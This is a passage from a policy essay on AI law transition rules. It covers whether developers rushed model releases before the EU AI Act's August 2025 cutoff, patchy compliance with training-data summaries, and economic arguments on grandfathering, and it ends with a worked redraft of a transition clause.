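| 28 July | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | Open |
| 2 August | *EU cutoff date* | | |
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Closed |
| 5 August | GPT-OSS | OpenAI | Open |
| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed |
| 21 August | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Open |
| 2 September | Apertus | ETH Zurich and EPFL | Open |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed |
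| 30 September | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | Open |

The list isn't complete. For example, it omits two August releases, Mistral Medium 3.1 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, that appear in a list of coding models on Hugging Face.

The table lists seven models released in the last two weeks of July, all from Alibaba or Z.ai, and three in the two weeks from 2 August, all from Anthropic or OpenAI. Counted by company, there was no burst in July, because two companies released models in each period.

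There is also good reason to doubt that the Chinese companies were trying to beat the EU date. Alibaba had released the original Qwen3 models in April, and at least some of the July versions were updates of those. Under the lifecycle rule, these updates would have kept the 2027 deadline even if released in August.

Releasing before the cutoff would have spared Alibaba little work in any case. The largest general Qwen3 model uses 22 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × (2.2 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the systemic-risk threshold, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Alibaba released all its July models under the open-source Apache 2 licence. The company would therefore have needed only a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

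Alibaba also doesn't seem to have worried much about the summary. On 2 December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's list had no summary from Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, although all three had released models since the cutoff. A company that doesn't plan to publish a summary has no reason to release a model early to avoid the requirement.

July 2026 was at least as busy for model releases as July 2025. The newsletter codingwithroby (2026) counted five leading models that launched or returned to service in sixteen days. The only relevant EU cutoff that summer gave developers little reason to release early, since it allowed makers of existing systems just four more months to start marking AI-generated content.

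### Why didn't OpenAI launch GPT-5 six days earlier?

The launches just after the cutoff are better evidence than those before it. Anthropic could have beaten the date by releasing Claude Opus 4.1 four days earlier, and OpenAI by releasing GPT-OSS four days earlier and GPT-5 six days earlier. If the companies had valued two extra years highly, they would probably have done so. There was also no lull in launches in August like the slump in truck sales.

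The August dates have several other possible explanations. The companies may have thought the 2027 deadline already applied to them. The Hugging Face list describes Opus 4.1 as a drop-in replacement for Opus 4, which came out in May, so the two may share a pre-training run. The AI Accountability Lab disagrees and lists both Opus 4.1 and GPT-OSS as missing a mandatory summary. OpenAI or Anthropic may also have supplied a model privately to an EU customer in July.

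The companies also learned the details very late. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, the European Commission published the code of practice on 10 July, the guidelines on 18 July and the template for the training-data summary on 24 July. Developers had known the cutoff date since 2024, but until nine days before it they didn't know exactly what a summary had to contain. Truck buyers seem to have rushed partly because they were uncertain, so uncertainty could have encouraged early releases too, but developers had very little time left to change their launch plans.

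Finally, complying late cost little because no fines were possible until August 2026. In the invented example, a company willing to ignore the rules until then could launch in October 2025 without delay and spend nothing on compliance for most of the first year. Launching in July instead would save it only about $3 million on a two-year model, less than the $4.5 million cost of releasing early.

### Competition, lobbying and staying out of Europe

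No developer is known to have said that it launched a model early because of the EU cutoff, and no known news report attributes an early launch to it. This is weak evidence that none did, because a company that had would have good reason to keep quiet.

Competition is a simpler explanation for most of the dates. The table has 16 models in 84 days, about one every five days, so almost any date a legislature picks will be close to a launch. In July 2025, Willison wondered whether OpenAI had delayed its open-weight model because it wanted the model to be clearly better than the new Chinese ones. If that guess is right, competition delayed GPT-OSS until after the cutoff.

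Companies can also try to get the cutoff date postponed instead of releasing early. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) describes a letter of 3 July 2025 in which 46 chief executives joined calls to "stop the clock" on the Act. A company with a model due in October would have been better off with a later cutoff than an early launch, because it could have finished the model and still had the extra time to comply. The EU kept the cutoff date, though it later moved the date for high-risk systems.

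Other companies respond by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, and it then withheld some Llama 3.2 models. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law, so the example is better evidence about EU regulation in general than about the AI Act.

A developer that withholds a model from the EU until after the cutoff loses the grace period it would have gotten by releasing earlier. A company that is unsure about Europe therefore has some reason to launch there before the cutoff, even if only to a few customers.

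Governments have changed launch dates more visibly by acting directly than by setting cutoff dates. According to codingwithroby, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 after a 19-day government suspension, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on 9 July after a government review. Both actions delayed access rather than bringing a release forward.

### January 2026 and January 2027

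California has required transparency reports on new frontier models since 1 January 2026. The launches around that date look more like the truck sales. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The next comparable releases from these companies were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both on 5 February 2026.

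Even so, the law is a poor explanation. These companies were already publishing model cards, which can serve as the transparency report, so releasing before the date would have saved them very little work. They had to write reports for their next models a few weeks later anyway. News reports linked GPT-5.2 to OpenAI's rivalry with Google after the launch of Gemini 3. Companies also tend to avoid launching products over the Christmas holidays.

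New York and Illinois will require similar reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Google released Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November 2026, but neither company had much to gain by releasing before that date, because California already requires a report on any new frontier model. Colorado's new law can't cause a rush to release, because it treats systems the same regardless of age.

A better test will come in late 2027, just before the EU's cutoff for exempting hiring tools. The invented example suggests that developers gain most from early release when a product is long-lived and its exemption is permanent, and a simple hiring tool can stay in use for many years. If vendors don't rush to release them before the cutoff, cutoff dates probably have little effect on AI companies.

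### What changed when fines became possible

Companies seem to have paid more attention to the enforcement date, August 2026, than to the application date, August 2025. Few developers published a training-data summary in the first months after the rules began to apply, and many more did as the start of fines approached.

| Date | Source | Summaries found | Summaries missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | Open Future | 0 for the three model families it checked | 3 |
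| 12 January 2026 | Blankvoort and colleagues | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Accountability Lab | 80 | 46 |

Open Future looked at GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's third generation of models, and found only short descriptions of their training data. All three companies had signed the code of practice. The group suggested that the companies were stalling until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish first. Its second explanation was that they didn't want to show that they all train on much the same public data.

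Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, also linked the missing summaries to the lack of enforcement. As of March 2026, they had still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. Four of the five summaries they reviewed passed their review, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss team behind Apertus. If small teams can write a good summary, cost can't be what stopped the largest companies, and releasing models before the cutoff would have saved them little on this duty.

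By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found summaries from all three companies that had none in March. Many summaries were still poor, so publishing one when fines become possible doesn't necessarily mean complying with the rules. In August the typical grade was a C for transparency, and between C- and D for usefulness to people such as copyright owners. The lab complained that no provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them.

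The share of models with a summary barely changed, from 39 out of 59 (66%) in August to 80 out of 126 (63%) in December. The December figure includes some models that didn't need a summary yet, such as Microsoft's Phi-3 from April 2024, whose deadline is August 2027. Leaving those out would make the share slightly lower. So the number of summaries doubled mainly because the lab was tracking about twice as many models.

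These counts are too small and too selective to give a reliable compliance rate. Open Future chose three well-known companies, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, finding no summaries from three companies would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 63%, because at that rate the chance of picking three companies that hadn't published one would still be about 5% (0.37³). The three cases do show that the legal duty alone wasn't enough to make every leading developer publish a proper summary on time.

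The AI Accountability Lab's lists are larger, but its list of missing summaries is preliminary. The lab found many published summaries only by following several links or by accident, so some that it lists as missing may exist. It may also have become better at finding summaries, but the rise from 5 to 39 in seven months is too large for better searching alone to explain, particularly as the January search was meant to be exhaustive. The threat of fines may have caused the rise, but developers also released many new models in those months and had more time to learn how to fill in the template.

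The release calendar has the same weakness. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had almost 300 months of sales data, and Lueck and Michael had 1,199 plots with different levels of risk. For AI, there is one EU cutoff for general-purpose models and about a dozen major developers. With so few cases, a strong effect would probably be visible, but a company that moved one launch by two weeks would not stand out.

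A better test would use the dates on which companies finished training. If models released just before a cutoff had spent much less time in testing than those released a few months earlier or later, that would suggest developers cut testing short to beat the date. Outsiders rarely know when training ended, but the AI Office could ask providers for that date and for the launch date they had originally planned.

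## Drafting a transition clause

The drafter of a transition clause must first decide whether older models should face easier rules. If so, the drafter must also decide which event makes a model count as "old", how long its protection lasts, what ends that protection early, who is responsible for derivative models, and which duties apply to everyone from the first day.

### Do older models deserve easier rules?

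*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) argues that the risk that the law will change is much like any other business risk, and that markets usually handle such risks more efficiently than government relief does. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow, 2003) gives the example of people who build too much on flood plains because they expect the government to cover part of their flood losses and ignore that part when deciding what to build. In the same way, a manufacturer that expects relief will invest too much in a product that may turn out to be harmful.

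A developer that fears a future rule on training data has a reason to keep good records now, unless it expects a permanent exemption for everything it released before the rule takes effect.

Kaplow's argument assumes that the new rule is good. If a government bans a harmless product, fear of the ban does damage, and relief reduces that damage. But he doubts that governments could limit relief to bad reforms, since a government able to identify them would presumably not adopt them.

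*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (Shavell, 2008) is more favourable to exemptions. Suppose a factory has a safety device that leaves a 7% risk of a $700,000 accident, an expected loss of $49,000. A newer device costs $20,000 and cuts the risk to 5%, for a total expected cost of $55,000. Society is better off if the factory keeps the old device, even if every new factory should install the new one. But if the accident would cost $900,000 and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4%, the factory should switch, because the total expected cost would be $58,000 with the new device and $63,000 with the old one.

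This reasoning applies only to precautions that last. A smoke scrubber works for years, but checking a tank for leaks costs the same whether or not the firm checked it last year, so Shavell sees no reason to let older firms check less often. He also points out that a factory with no scrubber would get the full benefit of a new one, so it deserves an exemption only if retrofitting one is expensive enough.

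Many older AI models resemble the factory without a scrubber, because no AI law applied when developers trained them. The argument for relief for these models depends mainly on the cost of retrofitting, which varies by duty. Removing data from the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples could mean retraining it for about $800,000, while reporting a serious incident costs no more for an old model than for a new one.

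Shavell replies that Kaplow's objection applies to strict liability, under which a company pays for all the harm it causes. Where regulators already dictate which pollution scrubber a firm must install, the hope of an exemption can't make it choose a worse one. This reply is weaker for AI, because no regulator told developers which records to keep before the first AI laws. Kaplow's argument is therefore stronger when developers could have prepared for a duty cheaply, and Shavell's is stronger when the duty is very expensive to meet afterwards. Shavell also concedes that some firms will start a harmful activity early just to become exempt, so exemptions are worthwhile less often.

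### Fairness, reliance and votes

When Congress tightened US pollution rules in 1977, it exempted existing facilities. According to Hsu (2006), supporters of the exemption argued that democratic governments don't change the rules in the middle of the game. Kaplow considers such arguments circular. Whether people expect relief depends on whether governments usually grant it, so their expectations can't settle which policy is better.

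A volunteer who published a model in 2021 has a better complaint about new AI rules than a company that released one in 2026, which should have expected them. Nash (2009), in *Allocation and Uncertainty*, accepts that fairness may justify exemptions where a new rule would greatly disrupt people's lives and communities, as limits on fishing can. Few AI developers face that kind of disruption. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that fairness cannot justify exemptions that lack significant limits.

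Another argument is that people won't invest if they can't rely on the law staying the same. Shavell agrees that the law should often protect lasting investments already made to comply with it. But he doesn't worry much about discouraging risky activities, because a firm that only has to meet a standard doesn't pay for the harm it still causes and so tends to engage in them too much already. Customers have a stronger claim. A hospital that built its software on an older model needs time to replace it, but a grace period can provide that.

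Exemptions can also win votes. Stavins explains in Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* that existing firms like strict rules for newcomers because such rules keep out competitors, while legislators can protect their constituents by putting most of the burden on factories that haven't been built. Untrained AI models likewise have no customers who would object. *Grandfathering* (2019), a review of environmental cases, found that exemptions remove the incentive to cut pollution before a rule arrives, but that they are sometimes the only possible mechanism.

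Kaplow replies that relief can win over opponents of bad reforms as well as good ones, and that it tends to go to those with political influence. He also argues that if interest groups expect protection whenever they lose a privilege, they have more reason to lobby for privileges.

Exemptions are also hard to remove later. *Billboards and Big Utilities* describes two 1998 Senate bills that would have made older US power plants meet the standards for new ones. One bill would have required this within ten years, but Congress passed neither. Huber (2011) thinks overly generous relief may have caused some of the worst mistakes in environmental policy, and calls the exemption for coal plants the most notorious. A drafter who has to trade an exemption for votes should therefore write an end date into the original law.

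### What makes a model "old"?

A drafter could base the cutoff on the day training started. Developers choose much of their data around then, so this protects the decisions that are hardest to reverse. It also gives developers no reason to skip the final tests. But usually only the developer knows the date, and a company could start a small run just before the cutoff and continue it for a year.

The release date is easier to check because a public release leaves dated records. But using it as the cutoff encourages companies to release models early. There is little sign that large developers have done this so far, but a single rushed release of open weights could do lasting damage.

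The third possibility is to count a model as old only if its developer released it before the bill became public. Nash calls this "retrospective allocation". US regulators have sometimes based fishing quotas on catches from before a regulation existed, so that fishers couldn't get a bigger quota by catching more once they heard about it.

Nash warns that firms eventually learn to expect this. They may guess the next date and act before it, or lobby for a date that suits them. He suggests varying the criteria unpredictably, but that is hard to reconcile with the principle that people should know what the law requires. AI developers would also find it hard to guess which bills will become law, because legislators introduce far more than they pass. Still, a company that releases a model after the bill is public has at least had warning. The approach also avoids punishing past conduct, as long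 as the duties start only when the law applies.

*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022) proposes "reverse-grandfathering", which uses firms' expectations of a rule to improve their behaviour before it exists. In the paper's model of nearly 5,000 large fishing firms on the high seas, this led to substantially larger fish stocks than ordinary exemptions or auctions. An AI law could similarly give a longer grace period to developers that had already published safety tests and a training-data summary. That would largely answer Kaplow's objection, but big companies with compliance staff would benefit more than volunteers.

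For most AI laws, the best cutoff is probably the date the bill is published. It is as easy to check as a release date and leaves developers much less time to rush out models before the cutoff.

### How long should protection last?

In Shavell's examples, a permanent exemption from new rules makes sense for a house but not for a power plant. US plants built before 1970 were exempt from the stricter standards for new ones, and when he wrote they still caused most of the air pollution from power plants. Old plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve, so the argument for exempting them weakens every year. Now suppose a house stands 30 feet from the road and a new rule requires 50. Moving it would cost tens of thousands of dollars for a mostly aesthetic benefit, and that will still be true in thirty years.

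An exemption for a closed model that is already deployed becomes harder to justify over time, because testing methods improve and its customers get better models to switch to. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so they justify a permanent exemption, but only from duties that would require changing existing copies. The developer can still describe the model and warn people about it.

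The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, went further in an early proposal to license frontier AI. It planned to exempt existing open-source models because, as a staff member acknowledged, nobody could realistically take them back. The aim was to stop companies from releasing the weights of more powerful models in future. Such an exemption is easy to apply, spares the many people who use these models, and removes one reason for open-source developers to oppose the bill. However, if every new law exempts whatever is already public, developers can obtain an exemption by publishing their weights. Kaplow's objection is most worrying here, because the most dangerous models would gain the most from being exempt.

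A grace period avoids this, but a long one can amount to a full exemption if the developer retires the model before it ends. For leading models, six months or a year may be long enough for that to happen.

The grace period should also start only when developers can find out what they have to do. In July 2025, Simmons & Simmons complained that the EU's guidelines and code of practice would arrive too late for companies to work out by 2 August which models the rules covered. A drafter can avoid this by starting the period on the day the regulator publishes its guidance and templates, although a slow regulator would then delay the law.

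Where some relief is unavoidable, Kaplow prefers compensation to exemptions, because with compensation a harmful product leaves the market at once. A government could similarly pay for a small project's safety tests instead of exempting the project. This would cost public money, and officials would have to decide who qualifies.

### What should end protection early?

A major change to a model is a natural point to end its exemption, because complying is often cheaper while the work is under way. In Shavell's example, a safety device would prevent $27,000 of expected harm. The device costs $22,000 and fitting it to an existing factory costs another $8,000, so exempting the factory makes sense. If the factory is already closing for renovation, fitting the device costs only $1,000, and the factory should no longer be exempt.

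Regulators can rarely see these costs, so they use rough substitutes. Under a typical US zoning rule, a building loses its exemption if alterations cost more than, say, 50% of its value. This gives owners a reason to keep their spending just below the limit. Shavell imagines a factory that doesn't build a cafeteria for its workers because the cost would end its exemption from pollution rules. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that US coal plants invested less because they risked losing their exemption.

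Looser rules have a drawback too. Nash and Revesz argue that letting owners modernise without meeting the new standards gives them even more reason to keep old plants running.

A limit based on training compute would cause the same problems. If an old model lost its protection once further training used a third of its original compute, developers would have a reason to stop at 30%. A lower limit might discourage them from fixing a security flaw. It is better to attach duties to the new work and leave the original training protected. The developer would then have to test the updated model and describe the data it added, which takes little effort to record at the time of collection.

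Ending protection only when an update makes the model more dangerous would also be a mistake. Shavell criticises the US rule for power plants for this, because a renovation that leaves pollution unchanged may still be a chance to reduce it cheaply.

### Who should answer for derivatives?

The simplest rule extends the original model's exemption to every derivative. Small developers then don't have to work out how much they changed the model, but developers can also build exempt new models from any old open-weight model.

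Holding the original developer responsible, as California's SB 1047 would partly have done, makes sense mainly before a model is released. Imposing that duty for a model that is already public would mostly discourage future open releases.

It is fairer to make whoever modifies a model responsible for their own changes. But without a minimum size for those changes, thousands of hobbyists would have to file documents. A minimum based on compute would miss someone who uses little compute to remove a model's safeguards, so the law needs a separate rule for removing safeguards. A drafter could instead cover only companies that sell modified models, which would protect hobbyists but miss dangerous versions that people give away.

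### Which duties should apply from the first day?

A duty should apply to every model immediately if it is no harder to meet for an old model than for a new one. The table applies this test to seven common duties.

| Duty | Extra difficulty for an older model | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | None | Applies at once |
| Publish warnings about known dangers | None | Applies at once |
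| Protect weights that aren't public | May need new equipment | A few months to comply |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Developer had not planned for the cost | Grace period |
| Describe the training data | Records may be lost | Grace period, with justified gaps |
| Prove that testing took place before release | Impossible if nobody tested | Exempt |
| Leave certain data out of training | Requires retraining | Exempt until the next full training run |

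Lawmakers often make this distinction in other areas of law. Shavell notes that US building rules on safety and health often apply to existing property, so owners have had to connect old septic systems to sewers and fence off dangerous sites. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies its reporting duty to older products that are exempt from most of its design rules.

Even reporting takes some effort, since the volunteers on a project have to read its messages and decide which incidents are serious. Limiting the duty to incidents the developer learns about keeps this work manageable.

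### Regulating companies instead of models

A law can avoid some of these choices by regulating developers instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, suggests covering any company that spent more than a set amount, such as $1 billion, on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

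They think a model's training compute is a poor guide to its risks. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some risks also come from how a company combines its models or guards its secrets. US law already regulates many financial firms at the company level, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can make an otherwise safe product risky.

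Under this approach, a company might have to disclose regularly whether it has found dangerous new behaviour in any model it is training, storing or deploying. It would also have to disclose major decisions likely to increase the risks, whether or not it described them as launching a new model. Because the rules would not require "differentiating between old models and new", they would cover a model from 2024 from the day they took effect.

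The three US state laws on frontier AI already work partly like this, because a large developer's safety framework covers all its frontier models. Even with this approach, the drafter still has to decide how long a newly covered company gets to comply, and whether it must document models it trained years ago. Companies might also split their spending between subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that such splitting would be obvious among so few firms.

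The paper doesn't directly address weights that are already public. A large company that still stored the weights of its old open model would presumably have to disclose a danger it found in the model, but the disclosure wouldn't change other people's copies. If the company shut down, or cut its research spending below the limit, it would no longer be covered, even while people kept using its models. Smaller developers and almost everyone who fine-tunes an open model would never be covered.

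Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that models well behind the most advanced ones could become dangerous, and say they have no very good answer for how the law should handle them. Strict limits on possessing or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, which helps no matter which model an attacker uses. A drafter who chooses to regulate companies will therefore need a separate policy for public weights.

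### Repairing a simple clause

Suppose a government publishes a bill on 1 March 2027 that will apply from 1 January 2028. Developers will have to describe their training data, test their models before release and report serious incidents. The first draft of the transition clause is one sentence:

> This Act does not apply to an AI model released before 1 January 2028.

A small developer can understand this without a lawyer. But a company could exploit it with a token release. In December 2027, it sells one friendly customer access to a half-tested model for a dollar, and the model is exempt forever. The drafter can prevent this by using the date of the bill and requiring a public release:

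> This Act does not apply to an AI model that members of the public could obtain before 1 March 2027.

An open-source project can use an upload record to prove when it released its model. But a volunteer who publishes a model in June 2027 now loses the exemption, perhaps without having heard of the bill. The law should at least give the volunteer until 1 January 2028 to test the model, because a fine for not testing it before June would punish past conduct. A startup that has sold its model privately to three hospitals since 2026 also loses the exemption, because the public couldn't obtain it.

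The company could also keep updating an exempt model. It might release one in 2026, train it more in 2028 than it did originally, and sell the result under the old name. To prevent this, the drafter can exempt only the version that was public before March 2027 and require developers to describe and test what they add. But a small project that releases an update every month would then have to run tests every month.

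An exception for changes that total less than 1% of the original training compute would help. For the model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the limit would be 150 billion tokens of further training, which would cost about $8,000 at the chip price assumed earlier. A project that trains the model on 1 billion more tokens each month would take more than twelve years to reach the limit.

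If the new rule covers only the original developer, that developer can have a sister company do the retraining, or an outsider can do it independently. The drafter therefore has to cover anyone who trains the model further and count related companies together. The exception also can't apply to people who weaken safeguards, since weakening them takes very little compute.

This fix burdens small developers the most. A startup that trains the same model on 200 billion tokens, for about $11,000, would have to describe its data and test the result. Under the EU's one-third test, it would have no duties as a model provider until it had spent about $270,000. Researchers who remove a model's safeguards to study it would also have to test and document their version if they published it.

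One problem remains that needs no trick. The exemption is still permanent, so a company could sell its 2026 model in 2040 without ever reporting an incident. The final version replaces the exemption with a one-year grace period and applies the reporting duty at once:

> 1. An "existing model" is a version of an AI model that members of the public could obtain before 1 March 2027.
> 2. The developer of an existing model must test the model and describe its training data by 1 January 2029. If records are missing, the developer must explain why.
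> 3. From 1 January 2028, anyone who trains an existing model further must describe the added data and test the new version before releasing it. This duty does not apply if the training weakens no safeguards and that person and related companies have added, in total, less than 1% of the original training compute. Training that only strengthens safeguards does not count.
> 4. From 1 January 2028, the developer of an existing model must report every serious incident it learns of.
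> 5. If members of the public could first obtain a model between 1 March and 31 December 2027, its developer may test it after release, but no later than 1 January 2028.

The clause still has gaps. Someone could merge two existing models without any training, or a series of strangers could each add 0.9%. Covering merged models would be fairly easy, but requiring each person to add up all earlier changes would be a heavy burden on hobbyists, who often can't find out what others did.

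The grace period also creates new work for open-source projects. A student who published a model in 2025 and has since moved on would have to come back and test it by 2029. Many such students would probably delete the download page instead. The drafter could let non-commercial projects publish a one-page description instead of running tests, but would then have to stop companies from avoiding the tests by releasing their models through friendly non-profits.
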